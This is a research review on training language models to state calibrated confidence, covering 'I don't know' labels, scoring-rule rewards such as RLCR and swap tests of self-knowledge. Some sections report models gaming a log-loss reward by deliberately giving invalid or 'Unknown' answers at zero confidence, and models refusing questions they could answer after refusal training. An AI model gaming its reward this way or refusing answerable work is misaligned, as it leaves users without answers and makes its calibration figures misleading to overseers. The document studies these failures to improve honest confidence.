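After this training, Mistral-7B still answered 52 of every 100 TriviaQA questions correctly, but its wrong answers fell from 48 to about 20. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from about 65 to 6 and right ones from 36 to 21. Sampling several answers from the original model and accepting an answer only when most samples agreed gave similar results on TriviaQA, with 53 right and 24 wrong. The token provides much of the same information without repeated sampling. The two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, answered far fewer questions correctly after the training.

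The objective still measures success against the writer's choice of word. If the writer chose "large" and the model gave "big" a higher probability, the target moves towards IDK even though the model is not ignorant of anything. The formula also depends on how far the writer's token falls below the most probable one, not on how uncertain the model is overall. If a model gives 20 possible years exactly 5% each, none is more probable than the writer's, so λ is zero and the model learns nothing about its ignorance. Real predictions are seldom so even, but the signal is weakest where the guesses are most evenly spread.

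The training also seems to change the model's internal activity as well as its output. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found that patterns in models' internal activity predicted more accurately after this training whether their answers were right.

### When the model changes and the labels don't

Lin's labels and the answers they described were both fixed before training. In most later methods, the model's answers can change during training, so they may no longer match their labels. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, use the term "dynamic conflict" for cases where the model becomes able to answer a question still labeled "I don't know".

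To see how often training might make an "I don't know" label outdated, Zhu's team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on MMLU questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The model improved on 69% of the questions where it had started below 50%. This is an upper limit on how many labels became wrong, because an improved answer may still not be right. The team also report that ordinary training on "I don't know" labels cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.1% to 28.6%, because the model refused questions it could have answered. They attribute this partly to outdated labels and partly to very similar questions with opposite labels. Their method leaves out "I don't know" examples on which the model improves in a trial run.

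Teaching a model new facts can have a similar effect on its judgment. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on factual questions and measured how well each model judged whether it could answer. Their measure was AUC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but AUC fell in six. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while AUC dropped from 0.74 to 0.52. Retraining the judgment afterwards brought it above its original level and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain.

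Ordinary tests can easily miss outdated confidence, as Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They used versions of Olmo 3 saved during pretraining. They trained the model to state its confidence using versions from the first 30% of pretraining, then tested it on later ones. Besides the full set of TriviaQA questions, they looked at those that one version got right and another got wrong. A confidence tied only to the question can't be right for both versions. The results below are AUCs:

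| Source of the confidence | 7B, all questions | 7B, changed questions | 32B, all questions | 32B, changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version's confidence, reused unchanged | 0.839 | 0.500 | 0.832 | 0.500 |
| Trained on early versions | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.860 | 0.688 |
| Trained on the later versions | 0.890 | 0.795 | 0.898 | 0.827 |

The reused confidence looks good across all questions because early and late versions mostly answer the same questions correctly, but it is useless on the changed questions. Training on early versions did better, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the later model's own knowledge. On the changed questions, an early version judging the later versions' answers scored 0.729 for the 7B model and 0.716 for the 32B model, about the same as the later versions scored when judging their own answers.

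Both groups recommend training on several saved versions of a model, with labels from each version's own answers. The same question then appears with different labels, which the model can only predict by using something about its current state. For the 7B model in the last row of the table, one set of added parameters shared across versions scored 0.795 on the changed questions, compared with 0.778 for separate sets.

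One experiment suggests that slightly outdated labels can still teach a model to consult its current state, though it tested explanations of behaviour rather than confidence. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. The labels described the model's original behaviour, which shifted somewhat during training. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. This happened only when an added penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour; without the penalty, the explanations matched the original behaviour better.

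### What carries over to new questions

Labels for individual questions also don't determine what a model learns from them. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. On topics left out of training, the predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.73 on average.

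In medicine, however, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Consistency here means how strongly the model's probability was concentrated on one option, right or wrong. When the model reliably chose the same wrong option, it predicted success. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When models trained on arithmetic were given questions about medicine or science, their predictions followed consistency instead.

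Yax and colleagues call confidence that follows a model's consistency first-person self-knowledge, because the model uses its own state. They call confidence that follows accuracy third-person, because it resembles what an outside observer could learn from watching the model's results. Lin's labels, which record how well GPT-3 does on each type of sum, would mainly teach the third-person form. On unfamiliar questions, the models in this study seem to have learned mostly to report their answer probabilities, which is useful because pretraining calibrates these. An answer key should add information about mistakes that a model makes consistently, but that information did not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

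Task format also limits transfer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning improved calibration on new subjects in two models, but the benefits transferred less well between giving a numerical confidence and making relative comparisons. Training on both tasks together partly solved this. If fine-tuning had connected the models' words to a single internal estimate, training on one task should have helped more with the other.

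*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) separates the two kinds of information in its method, EliCal. EliCal first trains a model to state how consistent its sampled answers are, which requires no answer key, and then corrects the result with a small number of marked answers. When Fu and colleagues tested EliCal on Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC on new TriviaQA questions rose from 0.69 to 0.81. However, accuracy fell from 67% to 62% on those questions and from 81% to 50% on the school science questions of ARC-Easy.

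## Reinforcement learning that scores stated confidence against correctness

In reinforcement learning, a grader marks the model's new answers throughout training, so developers always have a current record of what the model gets right. Most developers use it to reward only the answer, for example with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward does not depend on the confidence the model states, so training never corrects a misstated confidence, although the stated confidence may still drift as the model's parameters change.

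Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When asked for its confidence after training, the model stated between 85% and 100% whatever the question, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50). The model looked well calibrated on one other test, CommonsenseQA, but only because about 90% of its answers there were right.

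### A penalty for misstated confidence

Damani and colleagues' own method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracts the squared error of q from the reward. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p. That leaves p², which is larger for more likely answers, so the best policy is to give the most likely answer and state its actual probability of being correct.

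If an answer has probability p = 0.4 of being correct, stating 40% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.16. Stating 90% gives 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09, which is worse than the reward of zero for writing nonsense with 0% confidence.

The squared term also changes which improvements increase the reward most. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward when only correctness counts, but less than 0.01 under RLCR, so the incentive to attempt a very hard question is positive but weak.

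Other proper scoring rules can remove that incentive altogether. With log loss as the penalty, a right answer earns 1 + log q and a wrong one log(1 − q). A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence again earns log 1 = 0. An honest attempt with p = 0.4 has an expected reward of −0.27, so giving up is the better choice. Doubling the squared error has a similar effect. The table gives the expected reward for a model that tries its best and states its true chance:

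| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Squared error | Doubled squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.003 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues proved a general condition for avoiding this problem. At any stated confidence q, the penalty after a right answer may exceed the penalty after a wrong one by no more than the bonus for being right. With squared error, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never above 1. With log loss, it is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

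### Whether models learn to give up

To see if a model would exploit the log penalty, Damani's team built a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then could either predict the next draw or enter an invalid option. Trained with the log penalty, it entered the invalid option with zero confidence almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. Trained with squared error, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

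The same log penalty did little harm on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for squared error. A July 2026 comparison found much more damage on real questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on several datasets, including a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. Its accuracy afterwards was as follows:

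| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Altered HotpotQA, easy | Altered HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 42% | 63% | 21% |
| Squared error | 31% | 40% | 63% | 20% |
| Doubled squared error | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Log loss | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

On the altered HotpotQA, the model lost a larger share of its accuracy on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Giving up gives a higher average reward when the chance of success is below 50% with the doubled penalty, or below about 65% with the log penalty. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

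But the theory doesn't predict when a model will discover this strategy. The hard BigMath problems were well below both thresholds, yet the model kept attempting them. The two groups' HotpotQA results also disagree. Damani's team tested on questions that included all the necessary paragraphs, which makes an honest attempt more likely to succeed and could hide some giving up. However, their log-trained model also kept its accuracy on six other sets of questions. That model was more than twice the size of Tan's, and they suspect that both model size and training data matter.

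Developers who prefer log loss can fix this simply by shrinking the penalty. Tan and colleagues cut it to about a fifth of its original size and found no sign of the model giving up. At that scale, the incentive to give up disappears as long as the model can't state a confidence below about 0.5%.

### Results inside and outside the training domain

For the main HotpotQA experiment, Damani's team used 20,000 questions with eight paragraphs each. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model could not reliably answer many of them. For each question, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and then its confidence. In a second experiment, the team trained on 15,000 mathematics problems.

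The RLCR paper compares its method with a model rewarded only for correctness, and with a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether that model's answers were right. In the table, "error" means expected calibration error.

| Training set and method | Accuracy, same domain | Error | AUC | Accuracy, other domains | Error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
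| HotpotQA, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR made the model far better calibrated than the correctness reward did, with almost no loss of accuracy. The classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, but it carried over poorly to other subjects. RLCR had the best calibration outside the training domain in both experiments, though its calibration errors there were still large, at 0.21 and 0.25. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question from an unfamiliar domain, the model's confidence in competing answers often added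 up to more than 100%.

The gains from RLCR varied between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 0.09 when trained with RLCR and 0.38 when trained with the correctness reward. For Qwen3-8B, the errors were 0.23 and 0.36.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the team told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

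### Two other routes to the squared error

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first released in December 2025, arrived at the same reward from the threshold scoring that Kalai's group proposed. Suppose a user sets a threshold t and sees an answer only if its stated confidence q is at least t. On a rescaled version of that scoring, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and withholding the answer 2t − 1. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a right answer earns on average

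q + ∫ (2t − 1) dt, with t from q to 1, = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

For a wrong answer, the first term is −q and the average is −q². These averages are exactly the RLCR rewards. Stating 70% confidence is therefore equivalent to answering every user whose threshold is 70% or lower. Wu and colleagues had first tried putting the threshold in the prompt, but the model's refusals barely depended on it.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Compared with a correctness reward, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.56 to 0.18 and raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.90, while accuracy went from 36.1% to 39.5%. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, but its stated confidence, elicited by prompting alone, had an AUC of 0.71.

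A by-product of ordinary training did about as well. The training algorithm, PPO, trains a second network called a critic to predict the reward from the text so far. On BeyondAIME, the critic's predictions had an AUC of 0.88 and a calibration error of 0.06, without the main model stating any confidence.

Wu and colleagues also tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The AUC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so some of the ability to rank answers transferred. They conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge, which is too strong. The model answered 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.46, while always stating 0% would have given an error of about 0.06.

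*ConfTuner* applies the squared error through fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. If the model gives probability wᵢ to writing "i%" after an answer, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

Σᵢ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

Reinforcement learning has to sample one percentage at a time and score it, whereas this loss covers all 101 at once. The loss applies only to the choice of percentage, so it doesn't reward worse answers, but it doesn't improve answers either.

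Training on HotpotQA reduced calibration error on that dataset from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's calibration error did not change on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The trained models also ranked their answers better than models from rival methods did when confidence had to be expressed as "high", "medium" or "low", although they had been trained only with percentages.

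### Disagreement over the cost in accuracy

In Damani's experiments, RLCR improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, report larger losses. They trained three models on mathematics and averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests. Training with RLCR instead of a correctness reward lowered average accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 66.6% to 66.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

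Three of the six tests are small sets of competition problems, so the smaller losses could be partly due to chance. The weak incentive on very hard questions may also contribute. Damani's team used easier mathematics tests, where this effect would be harder to see.

Lee and Lee's own method also asks for a confidence r in the reasoning, and adds a second penalty to RLCR's reward:

a(q − r)² after a right answer, and b·r² after a wrong one

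where a and b are weights. With this method, accuracy on the mathematics tests was 56.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 56.7% for the Llama model. On other subjects, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR.

The added penalty means that honesty no longer has the highest expected reward. Choosing r and q to minimise the total expected penalty gives

q = p / (1 + K), where K = ab·p(1 − p) / (ap + b(1 − p))

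If both weights were 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating 40%. This bias probably helps because models trained with RLCR are still overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, so lowering their stated confidence brings it closer to their actual accuracy. On a subject where a model was already calibrated, the bias would make it underconfident.

The theory does not explain, however, why the version with only the penalty after wrong answers had the lowest error, 0.15. The best policy under that penalty is to state r = 0 and leave q at p. Perhaps the model's two numbers tend to move together, so that lowering one also lowers the other.

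Tan and colleagues found a related effect among rewards that do favour honesty, in that their expected value is highest at q = p. Some of these rewards punish overstatement more than understatement, and models trained with them tended to be less overconfident. This means that training stops short of the optimum, so the size of each penalty affects the confidence a model learns to state. One reward of this kind, which is close to half of RLCR's when the chance of success is low, also lowered accuracy on the hard DeepMath problems from 42% to 29%.

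### Calibration without telling answers apart

The score is based on the chance of being right given whatever cues the model uses, and it does not matter whether those cues concern the model's own knowledge. A model with no useful cues does best by stating its average accuracy, say "60%", after every answer. Better cues do earn more, as the famous and obscure bridges show. Counting lucky guesses, that model is right on 43 of the 100 dates. It could state its confidence in three ways, all of them calibrated:

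| Stated confidence | Average reward under RLCR |
|---|---|
| 43% for every date | 0.18 |
| 72% for famous bridges, 15% for obscure ones | 0.27 |
| 100% for dates it knows, 5% for guesses | 0.40 |

Training pushes towards the last row, the only one that depends on which dates the model knows, but it may stop at the second.

The Brier score measures how much trained models improve on the first row. The last column of the next table gives the score for stating the average accuracy every time, which a developer could do only after seeing the results.

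| Method, training set and test | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA to HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, HotpotQA to other subjects | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| RLCR, mathematics to mathematics | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| RLCR, mathematics to other subjects | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics to BeyondAIME | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
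| Wu and colleagues, mathematics to SimpleQA | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| RL-ARC (Qwen2.5-7B), mathematics to other subjects | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The models beat the constant within their training domain, usually by a modest margin. None of the models trained on mathematics beat it on other subjects. RL-ARC's low calibration error on those subjects comes more from lower confidence overall than from an ability to pick out wrong answers.

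Damani's team unintentionally trained a model to state nearly the same confidence for every question. They started with the correctness-trained model and rewarded only its analysis and confidence, not its answers. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but its AUC was 0.53 and its Brier score was no better than a constant confidence would score. RLCR's stated confidence, by contrast, covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

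Agents that take many steps to finish a task can reveal which cues a model has learned, because they can attempt the same task repeatedly. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, to state at every step the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. Four versions of a squared-error reward lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

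Hathidara attributes much of this to the agent learning its overall success rate. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agent got better at ranking steps early in an attempt, when it has seen little of how the attempt is going, mainly by recognising which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no reliable gain. In a second game, TextWorld, the agent became somewhat better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task in the first few steps.

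### Labels that follow the model

All the reinforcement-learning methods here grade the current model's answers. If the model learns when a bridge opened, the grader starts marking its answers correct, and the confidence with the highest expected reward rises at once. No one has to replace an old "I don't know" label. In Damani's HotpotQA experiment, accuracy rose by 23 percentage points during training, so labels based on the original model's answers would have become wrong for many questions.

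Damani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that RLCR carried over to new subjects better than the classifier partly because it may have helped that RLCR had to keep up with a changing model, while the classifier learned from a finished model's answers. Zhang and colleagues, who measured stated confidence after self-distillation in *The Illusion of Certainty*, apply the same principle in their own method. During training, they repeatedly sample new answers from the latest version of the model and recompute the success rates that serve as its confidence targets.

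Regenerating labels helps little when the model barely changes. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour and regenerated the labels every 30, 62 or 125 steps. This added 25% to 60% to the training time and brought no improvement, because the model's responses had changed little after about 250 steps.

Once training ends, the labels also no longer update as the model changes. If developers later teach it new facts, its way of judging confidence may or may not still work. To test how closely confidence training is tied to one version of a model, Wang and colleagues trained a single set of added parameters on two saved versions of Olmo 3 7B at once, using real correctness labels for the earlier version and random ones for the later version. The AUC generally collapsed on the later version but held up on the earlier one.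 Many ways of computing confidence therefore work for one version of a model, and some of them are useless for another. A reward based on the current version's answers can't distinguish the ones that will keep working on later versions from the ones that won't.

Later versions of a model seem to keep the cues that earlier ones used. Confidence training on the version saved 10% of the way through pretraining gave an AUC of 0.87 when tested on the final version, close to the 0.89 from training on the final version itself. Training on the final version and testing on the early one gave an AUC of only 0.67.

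### Agreement with an answer key

In these experiments, an answer counts as correct if a grader accepts it, usually by comparing it with a key that people wrote. Damani's team graded HotpotQA by exact match, so the best stated confidence was the probability that the answer matched the key's wording. A model that is certain who the answer is, but unsure whether the key has "John F. Kennedy" or "JFK", should state less than 100%. For mathematics, the team kept only problems with numerical answers, because grading errors can make training unstable. Tan and colleagues also warn that grading errors can distort the confidence a model learns.

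Errors in the answer key are harder to detect. If its author copied the wrong opening date from a plaque, a model gets the highest reward for giving that date with high confidence, even if better sources in its pretraining text disagree. Where no key exists, developers have to rely on raters or reward models, which favor answers without hedges.

People therefore still influence the confidence a model learns to state, because they decide which answers count as right, but their own tone has no effect. The model would receive the same reward for the same reply whether an engineer with the construction records or a historian with serious doubts entered 1911 in the answer key.

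## Tests of whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does

A model can learn how confident to be in another model's answers by training on a record of which ones were right and wrong. Suppose model A trains on its own record with the famous and obscure bridges and learns to state 72% for the famous ones and 15% for the obscure ones. Model B could learn the same numbers from A's record, because it only has to recognise whether a bridge is famous. Another model could also learn GPT-3's average accuracy on each type of sum this way, or a confidence that earns a high reward under a scoring rule.

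A swap test checks whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does. Researchers train models A and B on the same record to predict which questions A gets right, then compare their predictions on new questions. If A predicts better, it has a self-advantage. In the bridge example, this advantage could be large. A predictor that can only tell famous bridges from obscure ones has an AUC of 0.79, while one that can tell which dates A has stored has an AUC of 0.97.

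B might also be the better predictor of any model's errors, which would hide A's self-advantage. The remedy is to run the test in both directions. If S(B→A) is B's score at predicting A's correctness, the average self-advantage is

½ · [ S(A→A) − S(B→A) + S(B→B) − S(A→B) ]

If B predicts both models' correctness better than A does, and by the same amount for each, that amount counts once against A and once in favour of B, so it cancels out.

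### Early comparisons

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran this test on two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining text. Model A was pretrained on four repetitions of a high-quality collection, and Model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web pages. Each model was then trained to predict, before answering a trivia question, whether it would answer correctly.

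A alone answered 650 of the test questions correctly, and B alone answered another 826 correctly. A's average prediction was 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. B's average was 48% on the questions that only B got right and 41% on those that only A got right. The predictions were therefore partly specific to each model, but the differences could still be due to the subjects each model knows better. If A had read more about sport, its record would show more right answers about sport, and B could learn that pattern from the record too.

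Kadavath's team also trained each model to predict the other's correctness. The two models predicted A's correctness equally well, with an AUC of 0.863. B predicted its own correctness better than A did, with an AUC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. The team called the results mixed but encouraging, and found a similar pattern on the questions where the two models differed.

Two years later, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found less evidence of self-knowledge. They fine-tuned models on about 20,000 graded answers to judge whether a proposed answer was right. Mistral 7B learned to judge LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did.

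Kapoor's team give the example of Alice, who speaks many languages with varying success. Someone with a spreadsheet of her past mistakes could recognise a language by its sound and guess how likely she is to err, without understanding a word. To test whether models were doing something similar, the team replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so that only the question could help predict the label. A model trained on this data still predicted the labels fairly well, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. The model trained on real answers had learned both which questions tend to be answered wrongly and how to check an answer against its own knowledge. A different model can do either, and a stronger one such as Mistral can check answers better.

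Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to say "I don't know" to trivia questions, using labels from either its own answers or those of Mistral or Baichuan 2, two other models with 7 billion parameters. Llama counted as knowing an answer if it was right in all ten attempts. The truthful rate in the table is the share of questions that it either answered correctly or was right to decline. The other two columns are calculated from the published figures.

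| Source of the labels | Declined when Llama did not know | Declined when Llama knew | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 84% | 43% | 74.8% |
| Mistral | 92% | 61% | 69.0% |
| Baichuan 2 | 97% | 81% | 61.9% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs labels made from its own answers. However, the sets made from Mistral's and Baichuan's answers contained more "I don't know" labels, so training on them also made Llama decline more often in general. A measure called d′ separates the ability to tell questions Llama can answer from those it can't from the overall tendency to decline. It was 1.18 with Llama's own labels, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's. By this measure, Llama learned almost as much about what it doesn't know from Mistral's labels as from its own. The experiment also did not test whether Mistral could have learned Llama's labels equally well.

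### Llama and Qwen on each other's records

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, did the swap on a larger scale. They collected and graded answers to MMLU questions, then fine-tuned models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a given model would be right. They used the probability of "yes" as the confidence. Given only the question, Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

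The AUCs are more informative than these percentages. Llama answered 78.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always said "yes" would do about as well as either model by percentage, but its AUC would be only 0.5. At predicting Llama's correctness, Llama had an AUC of 0.747 and Qwen had 0.753, which again shows no self-advantage for Llama. Qwen, however, was better than Llama at predicting Qwen's correctness, with an AUC of 0.763 compared with 0.732.

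The next table applies the formula above to the published AUCs:

| Models A and B | What the predictor saw | Self-advantage of A | Self-advantage of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two 12B models of Kadavath and colleagues | Question | 0.000 | +0.026 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | Question | +0.031 | −0.006 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | Question | −0.007 | +0.025 | +0.009 |
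| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | Question | −0.032 | +0.042 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | Question and answer | +0.054 | −0.087 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | Question and answer | +0.001 | −0.029 | −0.014 |

When the predictors saw only the question, the average difference was positive for all four pairs. But these differences were only about 0.01, much smaller than the 0.18 gap between the two predictors in the bridge example, and may be due to chance. They are consistent with Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that models have little privileged information about their own correctness, but don't show that models have none.

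When the predictors also saw the answer, the average was negative, probably because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. If Llama has wrongly learned that a bridge opened in 1912, it will also judge the answer "1912" correct, whereas Qwen may have learned the true date. Another model would then be better at catching the errors users most need to be warned about.

Xiao's team also trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, the general predictor, on the graded answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared it with copies that each trained on one model's graded answers. When the predictors saw both the question and the answer, the general predictor did better on MMLU for all eight models, with an average AUC of 0.866 against 0.825. It even predicted Qwen3-8B's own correctness better (0.867) than the copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers (0.835). For Phi-3-mini, whose answers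 it had not trained on, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a copy trained on Phi-3-mini's answers.

Most of what predicts one model's errors seems to predict other models' errors too. But the general predictor trained on about eight times as many graded answers as each copy, which gave it much more practice at checking answers. When the predictors saw only the question, its lead in accuracy was about two percentage points. Every predictor also started from Qwen3-8B, so the comparison shows that other models' records are useful but doesn't rule out a small advantage for a model predicting its own correctness.

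### How agreement hides a self-advantage

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argued in *Masked by Consensus* (April 2026) that the usual swap test can miss a model's advantage in predicting its own correctness, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their data, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

Suppose models A and B each answer half of the questions correctly, and are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. B can predict perfectly which questions it will get right, but has no information about A. If B predicts that A will be right whenever B is, its AUC for predicting A's correctness is 0.80. A predictor with access to A's memory would have to score above 0.80 to show an advantage.

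Ashuach's team recorded the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each question, before the model began to answer. They then fitted simple classifiers to predict whether a target model would be right, using either the target's own activity or another model's. On the full test sets, the target's own activity gave no consistent advantage. Gemma's activity predicted its own correctness on factual questions better than the other models' activity did, but it was usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so Gemma may just represent questions better.

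They then scored the classifiers, without retraining them, only on questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. On three sets of factual questions, the target's own activity now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On two sets of mathematics problems, it gave no advantage.

The paper reports a factual advantage of about 5% of the distance between the best outside classifier's AUC and a perfect 1, so the difference in AUC is much smaller. An appendix repeats the analysis with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as an additional outside source. In that analysis, the advantage for the three original models was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUC, averaged over layers of the network. These figures imply that the classifiers using the target's own activity had AUCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed questions. At the best layer, the advantage was larger,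 at 0.03 to 0.08, but the implied AUCs were still below 0.6, so the self-advantage on these questions would be of little help to someone deciding which answers to check.

The choice of questions also affects the size of the advantage. Where A and B disagree, B's success is always a misleading guide to A's. A classifier that has learned to rely on signs of B's success, because they work on most questions, will make wrong predictions here. The measured gap therefore combines what A's activity reveals about A with the harm that B's activity does to predictions about A. Ashuach and colleagues consider a related concern, that disputed questions are harder. They respond that difficulty should hurt both kinds of classifier equally, whereas the outside classifiers lost more. But the outside classifiers would also lose more if signs of B's success were misleading them.

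Even so, both parts of the gap require internal activity that is specific to one model, not just activity that reflects how hard a question is for models in general. The test is good evidence that models have some private information about their own factual recall, but it is a poor measure of how much better than another model they would predict their own correctness on ordinary questions.

### Memory and calculation

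Whether a model remembers the opening date of one small bridge depends on accidents of its training, such as whether a page giving the date was included, how often it appeared, and how it was worded. None of this information is in the question. Two models of the same size may each know a different five of the 50 obscure dates, so an outside predictor can do little better than say that a model usually won't know an obscure date. But when a model reads the name of a bridge, the name may or may not activate stored facts, and that difference can show in the model's internal activity before it writes anything.

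The results by layer fit this account. For factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers, which mostly represent the question's wording. It became reliably positive between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, then grew. Ashuach's team take this as a sign that memory retrieval builds up as the model processes the question.

Much of the rest of the signal comes from the names in the questions. When the team reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, classifiers that used the target's activity kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance. Some familiarity with names is shared, since every model is familiar with famous ones, but some depends on each model's training data.

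Any competent reader can see much of what makes a calculation difficult, such as many steps or large numbers, and can learn from a record of the target model's past results how well it handles such problems. The target's own activity may therefore add less information about whether it will be correct.

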